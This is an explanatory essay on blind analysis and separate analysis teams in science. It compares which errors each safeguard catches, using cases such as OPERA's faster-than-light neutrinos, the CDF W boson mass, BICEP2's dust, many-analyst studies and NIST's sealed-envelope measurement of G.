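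This is a good answer to Weinstein, because astronomers can test whether each pipeline works on sources whose shape they know, without deciding which pipeline is the "true" one. The pipelines could still share an error. Doboszewski and Elder consider a common numerical artefact highly implausible in the EHT's case, since CLEAN and RML have little in common. They identify only one assumption in all three pipelines, the total brightness of the compact source. But both methods also have to fill gaps in the telescopes' coverage, which neither method creates.

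The EHT astronomers partly tested for this by removing individual telescopes from the data and checking that the ring remained, but removing telescopes only makes the gaps larger. The 2018 observations were a better test because they used an additional telescope. Doboszewski and Elder suggest that further observations by the same collaboration might amount to doing the same thing in the same way twice. Their suggestion undervalues the 2018 result, because the additional telescope changed the gaps that the critics blamed for the ring.

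They also reply that examples such as the dark-matter simulations were never robust, because the simulations agreed only within a limited range of assumptions. This reply keeps the principle intact but makes it harder to use, because scientists can see that their analyses agree but may discover only years later that the analyses did not differ in the respect that mattered.

Relying on agreement can also lead a collaboration to report less detail. The EHT astronomers blurred the sharper RML images to match the resolution of the CLEAN image and then averaged all three, which removed fine detail that only some methods supported. Staley calls this a weakening strategy, because it gives up precision to make the conclusion more secure. Galison and colleagues point out that it may have removed real features, for example outside the ring, along with the false ones.

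### Twenty-nine answers about red cards

Agreement is informative only if the teams could reasonably have disagreed. Many-analyst studies measure how often they do.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and all the referees they had played under in their careers. Two people who did not know the research question had rated skin tone from photographs, which were available for about three quarters of the players.

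The teams first worked separately. They then read and commented on descriptions of one another's methods, with the results removed, and could revise their own analyses before submitting them. The organisers expected this stage to make the methods more similar, if it had any effect. The final analyses still used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position, height or age.

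The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with very dark skin than for those with very light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and the other nine found no significant effect.

The full range exaggerates the disagreement, because the two highest estimates were extremely uncertain. The 95% range for the highest ran from 0.11 to 78.66. Of the 29 estimates, 26 lay between 0.89 and 1.48. But some teams reported uncertainties that were far too small. Three of the 95% ranges were 1.01 to 1.05, 1.20 to 1.21, and 1.70 to 1.72, though the organisers had to convert two of these estimates from other measures. Chance differences between samples cannot explain why these ranges do not overlap, because all three teams used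 the same data. A reader with only one of these results could not have told how much it depended on the team's choices.

Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs readily explained the spread. Part of it may have come from the question, which critics called vague, as Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025) report in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*. Some teams seem to have looked for a simple association between skin tone and red cards, while others tried to isolate racial bias by referees. Those are different quantities, so two correct analyses could give different values.

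### Seventy teams and nine hypotheses

The brain-imaging study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues used more precise questions. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reports that 70 teams received brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions involving risk. For each of nine hypotheses, the teams had to answer yes or no on whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to a particular feature of the task.

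*The Failure of Blobology* reports the proportion of teams that said yes to each hypothesis. The proportion was 84% for one hypothesis and about 6% for at least two others, so most teams agreed on those. For five more, it was between 22% and 37%.

These figures also indicate that a few teams can reveal little about the range of reasonable analyses. On each of two hypotheses, 23 of the 70 teams (33%) said yes. Four teams picked at random would have been unanimous about one time in five, nearly always in saying no. A collaboration with those four teams would have reported complete agreement on a question that split the 70 teams about two to one.

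Separate teams can disagree even more than this. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams tested one hypothesis on the same social-science data. A quarter of their estimates were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Differences in the teams' competence or prior beliefs did not explain the variation there either.

### One hundred published claims

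The organisers of many-analyst studies may have picked questions that were unusually open to interpretation. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) describes a project that tried to avoid this by randomly sampling 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. For each study, at least five analysts separately tested one of its claims on the original data. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

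Analysts reached the same conclusion as the original study in 74% of the reanalyses. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. But all the analysts supported the original claim in only 34 of the 100 studies. If every reanalysis had had the same 74% chance of supporting the original claim, five would all have done so about 22% of the time. The actual figure of 34% suggests that some claims hold up under almost any reasonable analysis, while others depend heavily on the analyst.

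Analysts unanimously supported nearly half of the claims from experiments but fewer than a third of those from observational data. Aczel and colleagues suggest that experiments leave analysts fewer choices because researchers control more of the conditions and measure fewer variables.

The effect sizes varied more than the conclusions. The project measured them using Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 of the original, and 57% were within 0.2.

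The analysts had read the original papers, which may have drawn them towards the published method or encouraged them to try a different one. The project also excluded studies whose results other researchers had failed to reproduce with the original method, so published claims in general may be less robust than those it included.

None of these studies had a known correct answer, so they measure how much analysts disagree, not how often they are wrong. The red-card teams all used a dataset that listed each player's club at the time of data collection, although many of the cards dated from earlier in the players' careers. If all 29 teams had controlled for club and reached the same result, their results would all have shared that flaw.

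### Finding mistakes and preventing bias

Klein and Roodman think that separate analyses are a powerful way to uncover errors and that competition between groups also encourages new ideas and quicker results. But they consider blind analysis a much more direct protection against experimenter's bias. Separate teams that all know which answer to expect can share a stopping bias, meaning that they stop looking for errors once they get that answer. Their agreement will then appear to confirm it.

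The speed-of-light measurements of the 1930s, which agreed on a value that was too low, may be an example of stopping bias. If so, separate experiments and different methods did not prevent it, but hiding each result until the experimenters had finished would have kept them from stopping because it matched earlier ones. Nobody has established that bias caused the error, however, so the case illustrates Klein and Roodman's argument but does not prove it.

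A 2025 brain-imaging study is at least consistent with their concern. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 teams or individuals analysed measurements made with near-infrared light. At least 80% agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a group. Agreement was lower on hypotheses with weak or inconsistent support in the literature. Most teams rejected these, even though the organisers expected them to be true. The teams may have favoured conclusions that matched what they had read, but well-established effects are also probably easier to detect.

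Separate analysts can reveal bias when they do not share the original researchers' hopes. In the project on 100 published claims, the average effect was 0.73 in the original studies and 0.49 in the reanalyses. Aczel and colleagues say the original researchers may have been biased towards large effects, the new analysts towards small ones, or both. If the original researchers were biased, the reanalyses exposed it years after publication, but blinding might have prevented it.

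The red-card study supports Klein and Roodman's view that separate teams are good at finding mistakes. After the teams compared their final results, the leader of one team noticed that controlling for club and league might explain why some teams had found no significant effect. The analysts then debated whether to include those variables, since the club and league data described the wrong period for many players. A single team working blind could have included them and never learned how much they affected the result.

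But the comparison also created an opportunity for bias. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to repeat their analyses without them, and let each team choose which version to submit as final. By then, the teams knew that removing the variables might turn a null result into a significant one. The teams had a good reason to remove them, but nobody can tell whether they would have examined the choice as closely if it had changed the results in the opposite direction.

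Klein and Roodman point out that a collaboration can easily use blind analysis and separate teams together. The muon g−2 teams compared their results under a common hidden offset, so nobody could tell whether a correction moved the answer towards the theoretical prediction.

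## Which errors does each safeguard catch, and which pass through both?

Klein and Roodman stress that blinding solves only one problem, experimenter's bias. Separate teams catch many of the mistakes that blinding doesn't prevent, but they usually start from the same recorded data, calibrations and theoretical models, so a collaboration that uses both safeguards can still publish a wrong result.

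### Nine sources of error

The table below compares the two safeguards when all teams analyse data from the same instrument. "Yes" means the safeguard usually prevents or exposes the error.

| Source of error | Blinding | Separate teams | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning cuts | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Picking events | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Stopping early | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Coding mistake | No | Yes | Yes |
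| Poor choice of method | No | Partly | Partly |
| Faulty instrument | No | No | No |
| Wrong shared model or input | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Selective publication | No | No | No |
| Deliberate fraud | Rarely | Partly | Partly |

Blinding stops the answer from influencing which cuts analysts choose, which events they discard and when they stop looking for mistakes. Separate teams give weaker protection against these three errors. They will probably tune their cuts differently and disagree about some events, so a signal that depends on one team's choices may be missing from the others' results. But teams that hope for the same answer can all bias their choices toward it and stop looking for mistakes once they find it. When a collaboration uses both safeguards, blinding provides most of the protection.

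Blinding only keeps analysts from searching harder for mistakes when they get an unwelcome answer. It does not reveal coding mistakes, and a sign error went undetected in the blind analysis of the earlier muon g−2 data. Teams that write their own code are unlikely to make the same mistake, so a mistake by one team will usually make their results differ.

Blinding does not stop analysts from choosing a poor method, because they can do so as easily before they see the answer as afterwards. Separate teams may choose different methods and discover that the choice matters, as the teams in the red-card study did. But they cannot tell from their disagreement which method is right, and they may all have learned the same poor one. Blinding the teams as well does not settle which method is right, but it makes the debate fairer because nobody knows which one gives the favoured result.

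If a detector records the wrong time or energy, every team receives the wrong number, whether or not the teams work blind. A wrong calibration constant or theoretical model has the same effect if everyone accepts it. The table gives "rarely" for these errors because a team may question the input and try another.

Selective publication can pass through both safeguards because it happens after the analysis. Klein and Roodman note that experimenters have sometimes repeated a blind drug trial until it gave the result they wanted. Medical journal editors responded by requiring researchers to register every trial publicly before it begins, which in effect commits them to publishing. Separate teams do not prevent selective publication if the same people decide which results to release. Before unblinding, a collaboration could promise to publish its result, but that would be a third safeguard.

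Klein and Roodman do not count intentional bias among the biases blinding can remove, since a dishonest analyst can look at the hidden data or alter them. Keeping a secret outside the collaboration, such as the frequency of the muon g−2 clock, makes it harder for an analyst to aim for a particular value. A separate team would probably expose a faked analysis by getting a different answer from the same data. If the data themselves were fake, both teams would get the same false result, with or without blinding.

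### OPERA's early neutrinos

In September 2011, physicists at OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. Neutrinos hardly interact with matter, so they can travel the 730 kilometres straight through the rock. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to cover that distance, so the neutrinos seemed to be faster than light by about 25 parts in a million, which would contradict the theory of relativity.

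CERN produced the neutrinos by firing protons at a target in pulses 10.5 microseconds long. Any proton in a pulse might have produced a given neutrino, so the physicists could not time each neutrino individually. Instead, they compared the arrival times of about 16,000 neutrinos with the shape of the proton pulses and looked for the time shift that best aligned the two. They had measured the distance to within 20 centimetres and synchronised the clocks at the two ends to about 2 nanoseconds.

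Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, explain that they worked blind by using outdated timing corrections, based on the equipment in 2006. With these, the neutrinos appeared to arrive 1,048.5 nanoseconds early, but the physicists could not infer the neutrinos' speed from that figure. They applied the updated corrections, which came to 987.8 nanoseconds, only after finishing the survey and all the calibrations. The difference was 60.7 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds and a significance of 6.0 sigma.

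This procedure kept them from adjusting a calibration to make the neutrinos faster or slower, but one of the calibrations was no longer correct. A GPS receiver on the surface sent time signals to OPERA's underground clock through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre. The physicists had measured the delay in the fibre in 2006 and 2007 as 40,996 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of 1 nanosecond. When they measured it again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer.

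The physicists traced the difference to a connector that someone had not screwed in properly. Too little light reached the receiver underground, so it took longer to register each signal. This put the clock 73 nanoseconds behind and made every neutrino's recorded arrival time too early. They also found that the clock's oscillator ran slightly fast between signals, which made some neutrinos appear up to 74 nanoseconds late and partly hid the first fault. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos were early by 6.5 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of about 11, which is consistent with the speed of light.

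A separate team with the same data would have started from the same wrong arrival times. The OPERA physicists also ran a second analysis, which compared each neutrino with its own proton pulse instead of with the combined shape of all the pulses. In a version of the paper written before they found the faults, the two methods gave 57.8 and 54.5 nanoseconds. After they corrected the arrival times, both results fell by 51 nanoseconds.

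New data from the same detector did not expose the problem either. In October and November 2011, CERN sent pulses only about 3 nanoseconds long, so that the physicists could time each neutrino. With the 20 neutrinos OPERA detected from these pulses, they could rule out a mistake in the statistical comparison, but the same faulty system had timed those neutrinos.

ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, recorded seven neutrinos from the short pulses. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) found that these neutrinos arrived 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. ICARUS used the same GPS equipment as OPERA, but its physicists measured the delay in their own fibre in December 2011. Their result therefore pointed to a fault in the part of the timing system that only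 OPERA used.

A third detector, LVD, showed how long the fault had lasted. It stands about 160 metres from OPERA, and cosmic-ray muons occasionally cross both after passing horizontally through a thin part of the mountain. In *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012) compared the times the two detectors had recorded for 306 such muons since 2007. OPERA's times were off by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds from August 2008 to December 2011, a period that includes all the neutrino data in the original measurement.

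### The mass of the W boson

OPERA's physicists could explain their result after checking the hardware, but nobody has yet explained the conflict over the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. In *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CDF II detector* (2022), the CDF collaboration at Fermilab measured the mass as 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV from about four million W decays. The Standard Model predicts 80,357 ± 6 MeV. The two values differ by about 77 MeV, which is only 0.1% of the mass but about 7 sigma.

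The CDF physicists worked blind, using a fitting program that added a secret offset of between −50 and +50 MeV, which they removed after freezing the analysis. That range was much wider than the uncertainty of the prediction but narrower than the discrepancy they eventually found. If the offset had been +10 MeV, the program would have printed 80,443.5, and the analysts could have worked out that the true result was at least 80,393.5, well above the prediction. If every offset in the range was equally likely, there was about a three in four chance that they could have told from the printed value that the result was too high, though not by how much.

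Blinding also made one of CDF's checks more convincing. The physicists calibrated their measurements of muon momentum using two other particles whose masses they knew accurately (Kotwal, 2022, *High-Precision Measurement of the W Boson Mass with the CDF II Detector*). They then used this calibration to measure the mass of the Z boson, again with the answer hidden, and obtained 91,192 MeV with an uncertainty of about 8 MeV, close to the accepted value of 91,188 MeV. A momentum error that raised the W mass by 77 MeV would have raised the Z mass by more than 80 MeV. The physicists could not have tuned the calibration to get the right Z mass, because they could not see the result.

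The check does not cover everything that affects the W measurement. A Z boson can decay into two muons, and the detector records both. A W boson decays into one charged particle and a neutrino that escapes, so the CDF physicists had to infer the W mass by comparing the data with simulations for different masses. An error in how they modelled W boson production, for example, might have shifted the W result while leaving the Z mass almost unchanged.

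In 2024 the CMS collaboration at the LHC published a measurement of similar precision, 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, which is close to the prediction and about 73 MeV below CDF's value (*High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment*, 2024). The CMS result also agrees well with the earlier average of all the other experiments (*Electroweak precision tests*, 2025).

A newer combination of W boson mass measurements, from May 2026, includes results from CMS, two other LHC experiments, D0 at Fermilab, and LEP. *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (Fischer, Haller and colleagues, 2026) gives the combined value as 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV. To compare the experiments fairly, the combination uses a single description of how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. This changes CDF's value to 80,432 ± 16 MeV, which is still almost 4 sigma from the others.

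The combination leaves CDF out. The remaining measurements agree so well that chance would produce a larger scatter 97% of the time. Including CDF lowers that probability to about 0.06%.

CDF's blinding makes it unlikely that its physicists steered the result towards a high value, or stopped looking for errors when they reached one, but it cannot show which experiment is right. *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) notes that even if a new particle changed the mass of the W boson, this would not explain why the other experiments disagree with CDF. The disagreement more likely comes from an error or an underestimated uncertainty in at least one of the measurements, and blinding does not protect against either.

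A separate team working on CDF's data might find such an error if it lies in the analysis. *Status of the W boson mass* reports only a few percent chance that CDF's 2022 result and its own earlier one would differ as much as they do, mainly because of the decays to muons. It suggests that only new measurements or an independent reanalysis of CDF's data may resolve the conflict. If a reanalysis gave the same value, the error could still lie in the detector or in the models that both teams used. Measurements with different instruments have so far revealed the disagreement but not its cause.

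### Dust in BICEP2's patch of sky

In March 2014, physicists using BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced a sign of gravitational waves from the first moments of the universe. Many cosmologists think that in those moments the universe went through inflation, a very brief period of extremely rapid expansion that would have produced such waves. The waves would have left a faint swirling pattern, called B-modes, in the polarisation (the direction of vibration) of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe.

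Ade, Aikin and colleagues (2014), in *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2*, found more B-mode polarization than they expected without gravitational waves. Some appears even without them, because the gravity of matter along the way bends the light. The paper used *r* for the strength of the gravitational waves relative to density variations in the early universe. Its best estimate of *r* was 0.20, and it disfavoured *r* = 0, meaning no gravitational waves, at 7.0 sigma.

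Dust in our galaxy also emits polarised microwaves and can produce the same pattern. Astronomers can tell the two apart by observing at several frequencies, because dust becomes brighter relative to the background light as the frequency rises. BICEP2 observed only at 150 gigahertz. A comparison of its map with older maps at 100 gigahertz disfavoured dust by only 1.7 sigma.

They therefore relied on models of the dust. These predicted much less polarised light in that patch of sky than they had observed, and the prediction proved wrong. Ade and colleagues acknowledged that the available data did not constrain the models well enough to rule out dust as the source of the entire excess. The 7.0 sigma significance did not account for this possibility.

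Planck, a European satellite, had mapped the whole sky at several frequencies, including 353 gigahertz, where dust is much brighter. The Planck collaboration released its measurements of polarised dust in September 2014. According to *Constraint on the primordial gravitational waves from the joint analysis of BICEP2* (2014), these measurements implied about as much signal from dust as BICEP2 had observed in total. The two collaborations then combined their data for the same patch of sky. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (2015) reports strong evidence for dust and no statistically significant evidence for gravitational waves.

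Blinding could not have prevented this mistake, since the physicists could have settled on the same dust models before seeing the strength of the signal. A second team that used those models would also have repeated it. But outside physicists questioned the models before Planck released its dust measurements. In May 2014, *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes* (Mortonson and Seljak, 2014) allowed for uncertainty in the amount of polarised dust. It found that the data favoured dust over gravitational waves and put *r* below 0.11 with 95% confidence. Other outside physicists made four separate estimates of the dust and concluded that BICEP2's data alone were not enough to tell dust from gravitational waves.

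These physicists had no better measurement of polarised dust in that patch than the collaboration did. They caught the error because they questioned the collaboration's assumption about the dust, which a second team inside the collaboration might well have accepted. They could show that the claim was premature, but it took Planck's data at other frequencies to establish how much of the signal came from dust.

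### What "blind" tells a reader

If a paper describes its analysis as blind, a reader can infer that the analysts' wishes had little influence on the cuts, the choice of events or the decision to stop. This assumes that the hidden quantity stayed hidden and that the paper reports any changes made after unblinding. The reader cannot infer from the description whether a cable was loose or a model was wrong.

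Suppose physicists publish 100 surprising results from open analyses. Experimenter's bias causes 30 of them, faults in instruments or shared models cause 60, and 10 are real discoveries. If blinding removed all 30 biased results, 10 of the remaining 70 would be real, so the chance that a surprising result is right would rise from 10% to 14%. A reader who treated "blind" as a general mark of quality would put the chance much higher.

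A high significance can add to this false confidence. OPERA calculated its 6.0 sigma significance using an uncertainty of 1 nanosecond for a fibre delay that was wrong by 73 nanoseconds.

Working blind can also delay a useful warning. Stopping bias comes from searching harder for mistakes when a result conflicts with theory, but that habit leads physicists to the right answer when the theory is right. If the OPERA physicists had seen from the start that their neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light, they might have remeasured the fibre before announcing anything. Instead, they published the anomaly as something they could not explain, kept investigating, and found the loose connector within about five months. If the fast oscillator had exactly cancelled the delay in the fibre, their result would have matched the speed of light, and they would have had much less reason to check either.

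Readers need to know exactly what the blinding hid from the analysts. For errors that blinding cannot catch, they can look for a test with a known answer, such as CDF's measurement of the Z mass, and for a second experiment that does not depend on the same equipment or assumptions.

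## What do these safeguards cost, and what happens when the opened result looks wrong?

Blind analysis takes extra time and limits what physicists can look at while they work. Klein and Roodman list three common objections: it slows the analysis, makes some steps difficult, and may hide something nobody expected. They consider only the last a serious problem. Separate teams mainly require more labour, because several groups do work that one could do.

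### Delays, keepers and leaks

In the experiments that Klein and Roodman reviewed, blinding slowed the work only because analysts checked it more carefully before opening the result. They give no figure for the delay. Some checks also have to wait until the result is opened. The KTeV physicists could not combine their four decay rates before unblinding, and the DESI cosmologists had to recalculate some of their uncertainties afterwards. Klein and Roodman therefore advise hiding as little as possible, so that little work remains after unblinding.

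Blind analysis also requires at least two parties, a data manager who hides the answer and an analyst who designs the analysis, as *Flexible Yet Fair* notes in recommending the method to experimental psychologists. This is a small burden for a collaboration of hundreds. The muon g−2 experiment needed three people from outside the collaboration to look after its clock. But a researcher who works alone has to find a colleague willing to help.

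Hidden information can also get out by accident, for example if someone runs an old version of a program or shows an unaltered plot at a meeting. Physicists at MUSE, an experiment in Switzerland that measures the size of the proton by scattering muons and electrons off it, designed their blinding partly to prevent such accidents, but not to stop a colleague who deliberately cheats. *Blinding for precision scattering experiments* (2023) describes how they protect the hidden information with standard cryptography and reveal it in stages, with two out of three people having to agree to each stage. No single person can open the result early, and the collaboration can still open it if one of the three is unavailable.

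Klein and Roodman say that none of the techniques they describe will work, and perhaps no blind technique will, if physicists identify signals or reject background by looking at events one at a time. They are less worried about the displays that physicists watch while a detector is running, since these normally reveal nothing about the final answer. At MiniBooNE, for instance, physicists could examine basic properties of events throughout the data. An open-ended search for strange events is riskier, because someone who has noticed a few on the screen will find it hard to design a later analysis that does not keep them.

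### A signal "on the first day"

Klein and Roodman illustrate the danger of missing a surprise by quoting Burton Richter, who later shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new particle. Richter was looking for a rare decay of the pion into an electron and a neutrino. An earlier experiment had found that fewer than about one pion in a million decayed this way, so his group concentrated on reducing the background. Then they heard that physicists at CERN had seen the decay about a hundred times as often as that limit allowed. Richter switched from delayed signals to prompt ones and found that the decay "could have been seen on the first day".

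Golub presents this as a case in which blinding seriously obstructed an experiment. But Klein and Roodman do not say that Richter's analysis was blind, and CERN's discovery dates from 1958, about three decades before E791 hid its signal region. Richter's group missed the decay because they believed an earlier result and did not look in the right place, which can also happen in an open analysis.

The anecdote is still a fair warning about hidden signal boxes, because analysts who are not allowed to look at a region can spend months studying small backgrounds without seeing an obvious signal there. Klein and Roodman propose letting analysts explore part of the data freely. If the full data contained 2,000 unexpected decays, an open sample of 1% would contain about 20, probably enough for somebody to notice. A surprise of only a few events would probably not appear in such a sample, so analysts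 would have to find it after unblinding.

Hiding only a number avoids most of this problem. The KTeV physicists could look at every event in their data because the secret constant entered only at the final fit.

### The price of keeping teams apart

Separate teams repeat one another's work by design. The EHT's four imaging teams worked on M87 for seven weeks, which makes 28 team-weeks for one source, before the collaboration began the second stage with its automated pipelines. The muon g−2 collaboration had five teams analysing the muon frequency and two analysing the magnetic field. Competition between groups can speed up the work, so the duplication may add less to the schedule than to the labour.

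Keeping teams apart also delays warnings. If one EHT team had found a fault in the data in the first week, it could not have told the others, and they might have spent six more weeks making images from bad data.

A collaboration could reduce the delay by having someone outside the teams receive reports of faults. That person could pass on faults that the telescope's records confirm, such as a failed receiver, and hold back suspicions based only on how an image looks. However, the teams would all depend on that person's judgement.

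### A fault discovered after unblinding

The hardest decision comes when analysts find a mistake after opening the result, because they then know which way a correction will move the answer.

Klein and Roodman consider a search in which the analysts open the signal region, find events that are clearly background, and realise they forgot a cut that would have removed them. Suppose a team expected two background events and finds six. Four come from a ten-minute period when a power supply was failing, which the team had forgotten to exclude. The table shows what the team could publish, with limits at 90% confidence.

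| Choice | Events counted | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish unchanged | 6 | An excess that chance would produce 1.7% of the time |
| Keep the events but treat them as background | 6 | No discovery, and a signal of at most 8.5 events |
| Apply the missing cut and disclose it | 2 | No discovery, and a signal of at most 3.3 events |

If the true average were 10.5 events, an experiment would record six or fewer only 10% of the time. Subtracting the two expected background events gives an upper limit of 8.5. For two recorded events, the corresponding average is 5.3, which gives an upper limit of 3.3.

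If the team publishes the result unchanged, it reports a hint of a signal that it does not believe is real. Treating the four events as background avoids this without changing any cut, but gives a weak limit. Applying the missing cut makes the limit 2.6 times as strong, which is also the result a biased analyst would want. Klein and Roodman accept either of these last two choices. If the team applies the cut, it should assess how the whole procedure, including the late change, affects the statistics. Ideally, the team decides before unblinding how it will handle such a case.

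Readers should judge the correction largely by evidence from outside the signal region. A log entry showing that the power supply failed would have justified excluding those ten minutes whatever they contained. The team should also exclude every other period with the same fault, including any that contains an event it would like to keep. If the only evidence is that the four events look odd, the team is choosing events by how they look, which the hidden box was meant to prevent.

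The count may also be too high even though the events look nothing like the expected signal. Physicists doing a blind analysis don't have to call such events a signal, but they may not adjust the cuts to remove or keep individual ones. Klein and Roodman warn that it is very difficult to estimate after the fact how likely each event is to be a signal. Some experiments avoid this problem by choosing in advance a statistical fit that weighs each event by how closely it resembles signal and background.

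Oser says that physicists who work blind commit in advance to publishing the result they get when they unblind the data, but that they may correct a mistake if they find one. They can do both by publishing the number they first saw, the corrected number and the reason for the change. Klein and Roodman similarly recommend that the paper state which cuts the analysts applied after unblinding.

Disclosure does not remove the bias in deciding when to look for errors. If the team in the example had found two events, as expected, it might never have checked the power supply, and a fault that had hidden four real signal events would have stayed in the analysis. A team can reduce this bias by listing in advance the checks it will make after unblinding and making them whatever the result. If it finds errors in earlier results, it can also settle the corrections while newer data are still hidden, as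 the muon g−2 collaboration did.

### Irvine's hidden mass

The physicists at Irvine who tested Newton's law of gravity with a hidden mass made changes after unblinding. They published their first blind result as it stood and their later improvements separately.

Klein and Roodman's account does not support Golub's conclusion that the group published an analysis "known to be wrong" because it was blind. They refer to improvements, and an analysis can be improved without having been wrong. For example, a better estimate of a small correction might reduce the uncertainty while leaving the first result valid.

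The group published both versions, so readers could see the result that nobody could have steered as well as the one that used the best methods. If the improvements had revealed a serious error in the first result, publishing that result without a warning would have misled readers. Klein and Roodman write that there is "no reason to publish a result known to be wrong".

### The sealed envelope at NIST

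A recent measurement of the gravitational constant, *G*, shows that a fault can affect an experiment differently before and after the result is opened. *G* determines how strongly two masses attract each other. Physicists have been measuring it for more than 225 years, but recent values differ by about one part in 10,000, more than their stated uncertainties can explain.

Two measurements of Newton's gravitational constant at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France, published in 2001 and 2013, agreed with each other but were well above most others. According to *Measurement of Newton's gravitational constant with the BIPM torsion balance*, the second apparatus went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States in 2016 for a blind measurement. Stephan Schlamminger, who led the work, wanted to avoid a bias that he called "intellectual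 phase locking" in *One of the great unresolved embarrassments of physics*.

In the apparatus, four outer masses attract four smaller ones hanging from a thin metal strip, and the strip twists. Physicists calculate *G* from the twist, the masses and their positions. Schlamminger's colleague Patrick Abbott weighed masses for the experiment and subtracted a secret number from some of the weights. He sealed the number in an envelope. With the wrong masses, the team could study the twist in full detail but could not calculate the true *G*.

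In 2022 Schlamminger was about to open the envelope when he realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He called off the opening and spent two more years on the experiment. An open analysis would have needed the same correction, so the delay cannot be attributed simply to blinding. Because the envelope was still sealed, he could not have chosen the correction to bring *G* closer to the French value.

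He opened it on 11 July 2024, during a talk at a conference in Colorado. For his team's result to agree with the French one, the secret number had to be fairly large and negative. It was, and he felt relieved, but later that day he realised it was too large. The team spent almost two more years on the analysis before publishing. In April 2026 NIST announced a value of 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, 0.0235% below the French one.

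The announcement does not state whether this value changed after Schlamminger opened the envelope. In NIST's publication record, the abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020, about one stated uncertainty below the announced value. The record does not explain the difference, which may reflect an earlier draft. Readers would need the July 2024 figure and a list of any later changes to judge how far blinding protected the final value.

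Blinding did not remove every problem from the measurement either. The team measured *G* with copper and sapphire masses, and in two ways with each. In the "free" mode they let the strip twist, and in the "servo" mode they used an electric force to hold it still and measured the voltage this took. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, found that the four results scatter about 2.9 times as much as their stated uncertainties allow:

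| Masses | Servo mode | Free mode |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 6.673642 | 6.674021 |
| Sapphire | 6.672637 | 6.673636 |

With both materials, the free mode gives the higher value of *G*. Kumar compared the torques (twisting forces) measured in the two modes and found that they differ by about 1.9 piconewton metres for both copper and sapphire. Gravity produces a torque of about 31,190 piconewton metres on the copper masses and 13,980 on the lighter sapphire ones. A constant error of 1.9 piconewton metres would therefore shift *G* by about 61 parts per million for copper and 137 for sapphire, compared with observed gaps between the modes of 57 and 150.

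An error that changed every torque by the same percentage fits much worse than the constant error, with a chi-squared of 12.1 instead of 1.1 for three degrees of freedom. This narrows the search for a cause but does not identify it or show which mode is wrong. The sealed envelope could not have revealed a small unwanted torque, since it hid only the masses.

### Golub's case against blinding

Golub argues that blind analysis "has little place in physics research". He considers it excessive because he sees surprisingly little evidence that physicists' expectations have distorted their results. He also objects that physicists often discover systematic errors only while they are measuring and analysing, and that hiding part of the data makes those errors harder to study.

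His best example is KTeV's secret sign, which he calls overzealous. It got in the way, and the physicists had to reveal it early. But they left the secret constant in place, so they could correct the mistake of hiding too much without giving up blinding.

Golub also points to Klein and Roodman's case of events that do not look like the expected signal. He argues that if physicists can reject such events for not matching their expectations, their preconceptions still influence the result. This is true, but every search has to specify what a signal should look like, and blinding makes physicists do so before they know which events the definition will favour.

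He ends with his mentor's remark that experimental physics is really all about character. Character protects well against fraud but poorly against an influence the experimenter does not notice. Schlamminger had his masses altered because he feared skewing the result unconsciously, not because he doubted his own honesty.

Klein and Roodman base their case for blind analysis mainly on the harm an undetected bias could do. When experiments were small, another laboratory could soon repeat a surprising measurement. A biased result from a large experiment may stand for years, mislead theorists or prompt an expensive new experiment. Klein and Roodman think preventing this is generally worth the extra time and effort.

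This argument is strongest when an experiment is hard to repeat and physicists think they already know the result. It is weaker for a first look at new data, when they do not know what they might find and could easily repeat the measurement. Golub's concern about unexpected events deserves more weight in that case.

### Does blinding change results?

Researchers would need blind and open judgements of the same thing to measure the effect of blinding directly. Medicine has many such comparisons. In some clinical trials, one assessor knows which treatment each patient received, and another judges the same patients without knowing.

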